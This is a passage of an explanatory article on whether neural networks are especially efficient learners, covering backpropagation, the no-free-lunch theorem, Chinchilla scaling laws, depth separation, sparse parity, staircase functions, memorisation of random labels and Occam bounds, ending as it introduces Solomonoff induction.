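# Are neural networks especially good at learning, and what does their efficiency imply for general AI?

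## What it would mean for neural networks to be good at learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program acquires a skill from examples, without a person writing out the steps. Most of it now uses artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Neural networks recognise images and speech, predict how proteins fold and, in the form of large language models, write text and software. Other adjustable systems include decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and program-search systems, which try pieces of code until one fits. All three are learning substrates, meaning the kinds of system in which learning takes place. It is an open question whether neural networks are an unusually good substrate, or only seem so because researchers have given them the most data and computing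 power.

How efficiently neural networks learn matters for forecasts of general AI, meaning a system that can learn and do nearly all the cognitive work that people can. If networks already learn about as efficiently as anything could, further progress has to come mostly from more data and more chips, but if they learn badly, someone may yet find a method that needs far less of both.

### A network with two weights

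In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes machine learning as searching over programs by fixing a template with blanks in it, then looking for the values that score best on a set of examples. In a neural network, the blanks are the parameters, or weights.

A tiny network with one input $x$, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show how the search works. The hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, so $h = \max(0, w_1 x)$. The output is $y = w_2 h$. Suppose the only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 3, and the weights start at $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1$. Then $h = 1$ and $y = 1$, which is too low. The loss measures how wrong the output is. With squared error, it is $(1-3)^2 = 4$.

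For each weight, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation starts at the output, where the derivative of the loss with respect to $y$ is $2(1-3) = -4$. Since $y$ is $w_2$ times $h$, and $h$ is 1, the derivative for $w_2$ is $-4 \times 1 = -4$. The derivative for $w_1$ is the output derivative times $w_2$ times the input, or $-4 \times 1 \times 2 = -8$. Both derivatives are negative, so both weights should go up. With a step size of 0.05, $w_2$ becomes 1.2 and $w_1$ becomes 0.9. The output is now 2.16 and the loss is about 0.71. One more step brings the output to 2.98.

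Carrying the error backwards in this way is called backpropagation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, held that its ability to create useful new features distinguished it from earlier, simpler methods. It also saves a great deal of computation, which is hard to see with two weights. In a network with a billion weights, nudging each one separately to measure its effect would take a billion runs of the network for every step. A single backward pass computes all billion derivatives and takes only about twice as much computation as one forward run, according to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

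### Four requirements

A good learning substrate has to be able to represent the computation a task requires, and training has to be able to find that computation. What training finds has to work on new cases, and the whole process has to run well on available hardware.

Representation is the easiest of these to satisfy. With $w_1$ positive, the two-weight network outputs zero for every negative input, so no setting of its weights computes $y = 1.5x$ on both sides of zero. Adding one more hidden unit fixes that. Cotra cites a theorem that a large enough network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another. But a large enough lookup table can do the same for any finite set of inputs, so the ability to represent functions can't be what sets networks apart.

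Training may not find a solution even when one exists. If the same network starts at $w_1 = -0.5$, the hidden unit outputs zero, both derivatives are zero, and gradient descent never changes the weights, even though any pair of positive weights whose product is 1.5 would fit the example perfectly. Large networks rarely get stuck this completely, but Cotra describes a similar worry that a network of manageable size might be capable of some very demanding job while gradient descent has almost no chance of finding the right weights. In 2021, she thought it fairly plausible that gradient descent would find them. For certain families of functions, theorists have reason to think that no efficient method would succeed.

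A good learner must also generalise, that is, perform well on cases that were not in the training data. The rule $y = 1.5x$ fits the example above, but so do $y = x + 1$ and "always answer 3". The small network learned $y = 1.5x$ because, on positive inputs, it can compute only multiples of $x$. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it reach one solution rather than others that fit its data equally well. Every learner has such a bias, and whether it helps depends on the problem.

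Neural networks suit available hardware because nearly all their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do in bulk. Kaplan and colleagues also found that most of the extra data in a bigger training run could go into larger batches, which many chips process at the same time, so the number of steps that must happen one after another hardly grows. The need to run on real hardware rules out even Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method with strong guarantees about generalisation. It bases its predictions on all the programs that could have produced the data, giving more weight to the short ones, but no computer can run it because its measure of simplicity is uncomputable.

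### Good at which problems?

In one precise sense, no learner can be good at learning in general. David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labelled yes or no, and a learner has seen the correct labels for six of them. The two remaining labels could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If every possible labelling of the eight inputs is equally likely, these four completions are also equally likely given what the learner has seen. Any guess about an unseen label is therefore right half the time on average, and a learner that always predicts the opposite of the obvious pattern does no worse than one that follows it.

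People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as a reason to build a special learner for each domain. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) sets that conclusion against the old principle that simple hypotheses deserve more weight than complicated ones. A hypothesis is simple in this sense if it has a short description, and the standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in some fixed language that outputs the data. The theorem counts every possible problem equally, and almost all possible problems are noise. At most about one string of bits in 500,000 has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself.

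Real data are very different from randomly labeled data. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of tabular classification datasets, used the networks' predictions to encode the correct labels compactly, and added the size of the compressed network to the length of the encoded labels. For most of the datasets, the total was much shorter than a plain list of the labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels had been drawn at random.

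A learner with a bias towards simple functions therefore does better on simple problems and worse on others that hardly ever come up. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows this for small logical functions, where a network does much better than chance on simple targets and must do worse on complicated ones as a result. "Good at learning" can then only mean good at the problems that actually arise. The compression result establishes that such problems have structure to exploit, but not that networks exploit it better than other learners would, since anything that predicts the labels better than guessing can also compress them.

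### What parameters and data buy

For language models there is a formula for how performance depends on size and data. The loss in this case comes from predicting text: take the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

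$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for the network's limited size, which would remain however long it trained. $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for training on a limited amount of data. Formulas of this kind are scaling laws.

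Running one token forwards through a network with $N$ parameters takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

With $C$ fixed, doubling the model's size means halving its data. A model is compute-optimal when the split gives the lowest possible loss, which happens where 1% more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1% more data, or $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. This overturned the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Most of the models in the earlier experiments were small, and runs of every length used the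 same learning-rate schedule, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

Hoffmann's team then tested the new advice. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

The constants they published for the formula were wrong, though. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula to them. The published values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The corrected values are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$, which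 give a ratio of about 20.

The corrected formula gives Gopher penalties of 0.05 for size and 0.13 for data. Chinchilla's are 0.08 and 0.08, a lower total for about the same compute. Given the formula's exponents, halving the data penalty takes nearly seven times the data, halving the size penalty takes a little over seven times the parameters, and doing both takes nearly fifty times the compute. These numbers describe one network design, trained in one way on one body of text, rather than neural networks in general. A scaling law alone can't show how much the design, the training method, and the text each contributed to the results.

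### Three kinds of efficiency

"Efficient" can mean at least three things here. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance. Training compute efficiency is how few operations it needs to get there. The cost of running the finished model is separate again, at roughly $2N$ operations for every token it reads or writes. These pull against one another, as three models with the same predicted loss as Chinchilla show (the figures are arithmetic on the corrected formula):

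| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Running cost per token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 280 billion | 0.54 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |

The largest model gets by on less than 40% of Chinchilla's data, but it costs about half as much again to train and four times as much to run. The smallest is the cheapest to run and by far the greediest for data. (The standard error on $B$ is more than half of $B$, so the table is an illustration and no more.)

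Developers who expect heavy use have good reason to want a smaller model trained on more data. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a model with 13 billion parameters that will process 2 trillion tokens in use over its lifetime. A model with 7 billion parameters can match its quality if it trains on more data. Training then takes more computation, but the total for training and use falls by 17%. Sardana and colleagues calculated this saving from the scaling formula, and they also trained 47 models to see whether small networks keep improving on so much data. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, the most they tried, although more slowly than fits to ordinary training runs predicted.

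*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the famous ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists ratios for individual models in its dataset *training tokens per parameter*. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 214 training tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 22 counting all its parameters, or 400 counting only those active on any given token.

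The case for small models gets stronger when a model can make many attempts at each problem. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) give each model the same amount of compute at inference and let it use that compute for repeated tries. One pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 70 passes through a 1-billion-parameter model. Under these conditions, the best choice is a much smaller model trained far past the compute-optimal point. This result calls for caution because the models they fitted all had fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the recommendations for larger scales are extrapolations. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any of the tries is right, which helps in practice only where something can pick out the right one.

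Researchers disagree about how much of the credit for all this belongs to the networks. Some think that gradient descent on a network is in effect an efficient search for short programs that explain the data, which would make networks a very good substrate for learning. Others put more weight on what goes into the networks. An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter suggests that better data may account for most of the recent fall in the compute needed for a given capability, and that a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale may account for much of the rest. Still others, impressed by how little data a child needs, think there is a much better learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

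## Theory: which functions networks can represent and gradient descent can find

If neural networks are unusually good at learning, a theorem might explain why. One candidate is the universal approximation theorem, which Cotra cites. It shows that a large enough network, even with only one hidden layer, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy. For functions with many inputs, however, the network can require more units than there are atoms in the universe.

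### The curse of dimensionality

Proofs of the theorem in effect build a lookup table. For a function of one input, they divide the input range into short intervals and use a few hidden units to produce the right value on each. With two inputs the intervals become small squares, with three they become cubes, and each additional input multiplies the number of pieces.

A cleverer construction wouldn't help much. In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved a lower bound for all approximation methods whose parameters vary continuously with the target function. To get within an error of $\varepsilon$ for every function of $d$ inputs, the number of parameters has to grow at least as fast as

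$$\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

where $r$ measures smoothness (roughly, how many times one can differentiate the functions before the derivatives get out of hand). With $r = 1$ and an error of 0.1, that means on the order of 10 parameters for one input and 10 billion for ten inputs. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs, which takes the bound to $10^{784}$. Smoother functions with $r = 2$ bring it down to $10^{392}$, but the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

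Small networks classify handwritten digits well, so that task can't be much like approximating an arbitrary smooth function. It must have some structure that networks can use.

### Functions made of small steps

One proposal is that useful functions break down into small steps. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, and if the number of these simpler functions grows no faster than a polynomial in $d$. They prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time has this property. (Polynomial time means that the running time grows like some fixed power of the size of the input, and not exponentially.)

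*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author, extends the argument to neural networks. Each step of a computation reads and changes only a few symbols, so laying out the steps in sequence gives a circuit of logic gates with at most three inputs each, whose size is polynomial in the running time. A few network units can compute each gate. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, $\max(0, x+y-1)$ computes "x and y", and $x + y - 2\max(0, x+y-1)$ computes "exactly one of x and y".

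A deep network can represent some functions far more compactly than a lookup table or decision tree can. One example is the parity of 50 bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A lookup table for it has $2^{50}$ rows, or about $10^{15}$. A decision tree needs just as many leaves, because it can't determine the parity until it has checked every bit. But parity can also be computed by a chain of 49 gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A deep network can implement that chain with fewer than 3,000 units, most of which only carry bits forward to later layers.

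Danhofer and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about approximating compositionally sparse functions with real-valued inputs. To approximate such a function of $d$ inputs to within an error $\varepsilon$, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters, but a deep network whose wiring matches the function's steps needs only about $d\varepsilon^{-2}$. With 784 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about $10^{784}$ parameters for the shallow network and 78,000 for the deep one, ignoring constants.

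This gets rid of the curse of dimensionality for any task that people or machines can already do quickly, which surely includes reading digits. But it does little to single out neural networks, because the proof relies on logic circuits, which are just as efficient, as are ordinary computer programs. It does show that models that can't chain many small steps, such as single decision trees and networks with one hidden layer, are at a disadvantage.

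### What depth adds

Depth-separation theorems make the advantage of chaining precise. They identify functions that a deep network can represent cheaply and a shallower one can't. Telgarsky proved one in 2016 with a construction that uses only a single input. It starts from a tent-shaped function,

$$T(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max\left(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Two hidden units are enough to compute it.

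Applying $T$ to its own output produces two tents. As $x$ moves from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so $T(T(x))$ draws a complete tent over that half, and it draws another over the other half. Each further application doubles the number of tents. After twenty applications, a network with 40 hidden units produces 524,288 tents, made of about a million straight segments. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend to the graph, so an exact copy would need about a million units. With far fewer units, the graph would have to cut straight across most of the tents.

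Eldan and Shamir proved a similar result the same year for functions that depend only on the distance from a central point. As Poggio describes it, a depth-three network can represent some of these functions with a modest number of units, but any depth-two network needs exponentially many even to approximate them.

Practical tasks don't require learning a sawtooth with half a million teeth. All of these results also concern only whether suitable weights exist. The results on whether training can find them are less encouraging.

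### Compact functions that nobody can learn

Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most computer scientists believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to use them to build small circuits, each containing a secret key, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from coin flips. A learner that could predict such a circuit's outputs on new inputs could distinguish them from coin flips, and so would break the cryptography.

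Therefore, no method can learn every small circuit from examples in polynomial time. As Danhofer and colleagues point out, the result holds whatever form the learner gives its hypotheses, so it limits program search and decision trees as much as networks. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over problems that are mostly noise, it concerns circuits that are short, fast and completely regular. If the key has 128 bits, around 140 examples contain enough information to determine it, and a learner with unlimited computing time, such as Solomonoff induction, would succeed. But an exhaustive search might have to try all $2^{128}$ keys, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

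Ordinary functions built from small steps may also be hard to learn, even though cryptographers didn't design them to be. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies deep convolutional networks, whose units each process a small patch of the input. Such a network can learn efficiently when the target depends only on small local groups of inputs. But when networks of this type generate the target functions, those functions can't be learned efficiently in high dimensions, even by a learner that perfectly matches the generator. Real images are learnable, so they must have helpful properties beyond a layered structure.

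Cryptography limits all learners alike. For problems that some efficient method can learn, Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent is in principle at no disadvantage. If some algorithm can learn something from examples in polynomial time, then stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of examples, can train a network of polynomial size to do the same. Their proof chooses the starting weights so that the network already contains a working copy of the other algorithm, and training mainly serves to write the examples into its memory. The result shows what SGD can be made to simulate, but it leaves open what happens when training starts from random weights, as it does in practice.

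### Sparse parity: few examples, much computation

Theorists often study that case with a problem called sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label is the parity of $k$ of them. The learner has to work out which $k$ bits determine the label.

With 50 bits and 3 relevant ones, there are 19,600 possible subsets. Each labelled example rules out, on average, half of the wrong ones. After 15 examples, about 0.6 wrong subsets remain on average, and after 20 examples about 0.02, so 20 examples are almost always enough to pin down the answer. Computation is a different story, as the arithmetic for a larger version shows:

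| | 50 bits, 3 relevant | 1,000 bits, 10 relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that suffice in principle | about 20 | about 85 |
| Subsets to check by brute force | 19,600 | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Examples for Gaussian elimination | a few more than 50 | a few more than 1,000 |
| Bit operations for Gaussian elimination | about 10⁵ | about 10⁹ |

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, works here because each example is an equation about which bits matter. It is by far the best method for the larger puzzle, but a few wrong labels make it fail. Computer scientists believe that when a small fraction of the labels are wrong, every method needs a number of steps that grows like $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, and they have built cryptographic schemes on that belief.

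The puzzle is hard for gradient descent because a partly right guess does no better than a completely wrong one. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, parity is a product. If the label is $x_1x_2x_3$, the guess $x_1x_2x_4$ has two of the three bits right. Multiplying the guess by the label gives $x_3x_4$, which averages zero, so the guess agrees with the label exactly half the time, as would a guess with every bit wrong. A learner that gets only noisy averages of the data, as gradient descent more or less does, therefore needs on the order of $n^k$ measurements to find $k$ relevant bits among $n$. For 3 relevant bits among 50, $n^k$ is 125,000, whereas 20 examples would suffice in principle.

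In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close ordinary networks come to that limit by training 15 network configurations on puzzles with 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration solved every puzzle within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of steps grew roughly as theory predicts for learners of this kind. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for most of training, then rose sharply.

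If the networks had found the answer by random guessing, some of the million runs would have finished unusually early, but none did. Barak and colleagues traced the mechanism using a single hidden unit whose weights all start at 1. Suppose there are five bits and the label is $x_1x_2$. Calculating the average gradient by hand shows that the first step raises the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16. A single unit can't compute parity, so its error stays high, but its weights already show which bits matter. The gap between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks as $n$ and $k$ grow, and the number of examples needed to distinguish it from noise grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$.

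In most of these experiments the networks saw fresh examples at every step, so more computation also meant more data. When Barak and colleagues instead trained networks repeatedly on a smaller, fixed set of examples, the networks first memorised the set and only much later got new cases right, but they needed far fewer than $n^k$ examples. The amount of data a network uses in training can therefore be a poor guide to the amount it needs, because some of that data may serve only to allow more training steps.

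Sparse parity gives mixed evidence on whether networks are a good substrate for learning. On clean labels, a method from a school textbook easily beats them, but they do much better than learners that can only reweight a list of features chosen in advance. To handle every version of the puzzle, such a learner needs roughly one feature for each possible subset of relevant bits, or about 19,600 when 3 of 50 bits are relevant. A network can adjust its features as it learns, which is why Barak and colleagues could solve their puzzles with as little as a single unit, if its activation was wave-shaped.

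### Staircases

Sparse parity is hard because nothing simpler leads up to the answer. Staircase functions add the missing lower steps. An example with ten relevant bits is

$$y = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

The last term on its own is the parity of ten of the 1,000 bits, and there are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose those ten. But $y$ also correlates with $x_1$ alone, so a learner can find that bit by checking at most 1,000 candidates. It can then find $x_2$ by checking which other bit, multiplied by $x_1$, correlates with $y$. Continuing in this way, it finds all ten bits in fewer than 10,000 checks.

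Gradient descent can climb the staircase in much the same way. In 2021, Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD learns staircase functions in polynomial time when it trains a specialised deep network one layer at a time. Many ordinary-looking functions are staircases. For example, Danhofer and colleagues note that small decision trees generally are, provided each input bit has its own random bias towards 0 or 1.

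Two papers from 2026 extend the idea beyond bits. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proposes a general test for when depth helps learning. Each layer must make a new low-degree signal visible to the next, meaning a pattern that involves only a few of the features built so far. Arbitrary compositions fail this test, even if a deep network could represent them compactly. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* calculates that methods that ignore intermediate structure and go straight from $d$ inputs to the answer need about $d^{\kappa}$ examples to learn a polynomial of degree $\kappa$, which for 100 inputs and degree 8 is $10^{16}$. Layered methods can need fewer examples because they first pick out useful low-degree features and then combine them.

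This is probably the best theoretical account so far of what deep networks are good at, but it is less clear that this strength makes them special. A simple program that looked for one more relevant bit at a time would learn the staircase function above just as well, if somebody told it to look for products of bits.

### When the data contain the steps

A function without a staircase becomes much easier to learn if the training data supply one. Suppose each example of the ten-bit parity puzzle also lists the running product: the first relevant bit, then the product of the first two, and so on up to the label. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so the learner again chooses among at most 1,000 candidates at a time.

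In 2023, Eran Malach proved a very general version of this. For any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, there is a dataset from which a next-token predictor can learn to compute it by writing out the intermediate steps one token at a time. Language models are next-token predictors, but Malach's theorem holds even for linear predictors. This is because any computation breaks down into gates, and linear rules can handle gates such as "x and y", which holds exactly when $x + y \geq 2$. "Exactly one of x and y" is not linear, but it can be computed in a few linear steps. In Poggio's version of the theorem, the data and training time are polynomial in the number of gates.

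The theorem doesn't contradict the cryptographic limit. To teach a predictor one of the unlearnable circuits, the dataset would have to include the values inside the circuit, and those would reveal the key. In Malach's result, the difficulty lies in producing the data, because whoever writes out the steps must already have solved the hard part.

Danhofer and colleagues think this may help explain the success of language models, because human writing is full of intermediate results. They also conjecture that models reason better when they write out their steps before answering because each step is a small problem that the model was able to learn. If they are right, much of the models' success is due to the people who wrote the text they were trained on.

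*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) makes a related case for deep networks by proving that SGD can train a residual network to learn all the labels in a hierarchy in polynomial time. The proof assumes that each example comes with many labels and that the hierarchy isn't given to the learner. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and every other label is an easy function of simpler ones. For a photograph, the lowest labels might be "dark region" or "curved line", the next "wheel" or "window", and a higher one "car". In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer below. The early layers learn the simple labels, and the later layers build on them.

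Earlier guarantees of this sort covered only shallow computations, whose depth grew no faster than the logarithm of their size. Daniely's guarantee has no such limit. For any circuit of polynomial size, the network can learn some hierarchy of labels that leads up to it.

He also gives a reason to expect such hierarchies. He models a human teacher's brain as a circuit and lets each label be a majority vote among a few of its neurons, chosen at random. With enough of these labels, a learnable hierarchy appears, even though the teacher never explains how the circuit works. On this view, the internet is a vast collection of hints about how human brains compute things, and language models succeed largely because the hints range from very easy to very hard. The hypothesis is interesting, but the theorem about random neurons falls far short of showing that real text has this property.

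### How far the theorems reach

Daniely's proof applies to networks trained one layer at a time, and it requires every example to have all its correct labels. As he acknowledges, a picture of a dog usually comes with the label "dog" or the label "animal", but not both. Engineers train all layers together, and Barak and colleagues give an example in which training a deep network this way reaches nearly perfect accuracy, while training it layer by layer does no better than chance.

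A polynomial guarantee can also be extremely weak. Daniely's bound on the error depends on the number of labels, the complexity of the rules that connect them, and several other constants. If there are 100 labels and each rule combines just two simpler ones, the bound guarantees nothing until the training set has more than $10^{29}$ examples. This assumes the most favourable values for the other constants and sets any factor hidden by the notation to one. The bound also requires over 2,000 layers per level of the hierarchy. Bounds like this are usually very loose, and their purpose is to show that the resources needed don't grow exponentially. They don't establish whether a network needs a thousand examples of something or a billion, which is what sample efficiency is about.

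Many of the other results assume equally artificial conditions, such as networks with only two layers, or training that never uses the same example twice. Danhofer and colleagues cite work showing that letting a network reuse examples can change how much data it needs and which functions it learns quickly. They also say it is still an open question which compositional functions gradient descent can learn, how much help it needs from intermediate labels, and whether it can discover the component steps without any.

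The biggest gap is that nobody has proved that images, language or scientific data have the staircase-like structure these theorems require. Theorists mostly infer this structure from the success of deep learning, so using it to explain that success would be circular. Some independent evidence comes from inside trained networks. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's internal activity barely varies in many directions, as one would expect if the network kept the coarse structure of the data and dropped the fine detail. They conjecture that this reflects a hierarchy of features.

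Theorems that assume fresh examples at every step also do not address a puzzle that arises when the training set is finite. Many networks have enough parameters to memorise every training example, and a network that did only that would score perfectly on those examples but be useless on new ones.

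## Theory: why networks that could memorise their data generalise

Ordinary image networks can memorise random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained standard networks without changing any settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception design with about 1.6 million parameters, got all 50,000 random labels right. On new photographs it scored 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also got every training photograph right, but it scored 85.75% on new ones.

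Memorising random labels wasn't hard for these networks. It took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels, and it still worked when random noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network memorised 95% of the random labels.

Memorising data doesn't take many parameters either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ inputs, using $2n + d$ parameters. The first $d$ parameters project the examples onto a line, giving each a different position. The network has one hidden unit per example, which switches on just before that example's position. The output weights can then be set one at a time from left to right, each chosen so that the network fits that unit's example. This works without changing the output for earlier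 examples, because the new unit is still off for them. Fitting CIFAR-10 this way takes a little over 100,000 parameters, about a sixteenth as many as Inception had.

The classical account of generalisation has trouble with these results. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain, it relies on capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. If a low-capacity class contains a function that fits a large sample, that function will probably do about as well on new cases, because the class is too rigid to match so many labels by luck. (Capacity is not the number of parameters. The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter and unlimited capacity.)

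Gradient descent found functions that fit random labels, so we can't defend the account by supposing that training reaches only a small, rigid part of what a network can represent. The usual devices for discouraging memorisation don't explain the results either, since Inception scored 85.75% without any of them and only about 89% with them. The network and the training procedure were the same in both experiments, so an explanation has to involve the labels.

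### How many examples a short rule needs

A short proof connects generalisation to the length of the rule that a learner finds. Fix a code for writing down rules before seeing any data, and suppose the learner finds a rule $K$ bits long that gets all $n$ training examples right. Count a rule as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases. The chance that one particular bad rule gets $n$ independent examples right is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $2^K$ rules of this length, so the chance that any bad one survives is at most $2^K e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

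$$n = \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With that many examples, a $K$-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 5% error and 95% confidence, a rule of 1,000 bits needs $(693 + 3)/0.05$, or about 14,000 examples, and a rule of a million bits needs about 14 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds only 216 examples.

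Results of this kind are known as Occam bounds, and they are the formal link between simplicity and sample efficiency. A learner that can find a rule half as long needs about half as many examples for the same guarantee. Rules that make some mistakes in training cost more. In the version that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses, the true error can exceed the training error by at most

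$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

so keeping the gap under 5 percentage points for a 1,000-bit rule takes about 139,000 examples.

The small Inception network, stored at 32 bits per parameter, is a rule of about 53 million bits. At that size, it would need 730 million examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The bound is only useful if the trained network can be compressed to a much smaller size, which depends on the labels. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and no code can shorten most such lists by much. A network that reproduces the list therefore can't be compressed much below that size, and the formula then gives an error limit of 230%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100%. For true labels, Wilson cites work that compressed a network with millions of parameters far enough to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10,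 with 95% confidence. The bound therefore distinguishes training on true labels from training on random ones, which capacity could not do.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to reading such results as support for Occam's razor. The proof depends only on the number of rules, so any list of $2^{1000}$ rules fixed in advance would get the same guarantee, however convoluted the rules. Which rules are short also depends on the code used to describe them. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function, as opposed to the size of a class, to good generalisation. In their view, the compression bounds are tight only when the data happen to suit the code, which is an assumption about the world.

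They are right about what the theorem proves, but networks trained on real data do compress, under codes that nobody designed around the right answers. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons. The world might be simple, or the way people collect and sort data might put simple patterns into the data. The explanation might also differ by domain. For photographs, they cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images share statistical regularities, such as power-law correlations, that deep networks are well suited to exploit.

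### Solomonoff's ideal

Solomonoff induction, which bases its predictions on every program that could have produced the data, takes the preference for short rules as far as it can go. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of a string of bits $x$:

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. A program 20 bits shorter than another gets about a million times as much weight. The predicted probability of a given next bit is the probability of the string with that bit added, divided by the probability of the string so far.

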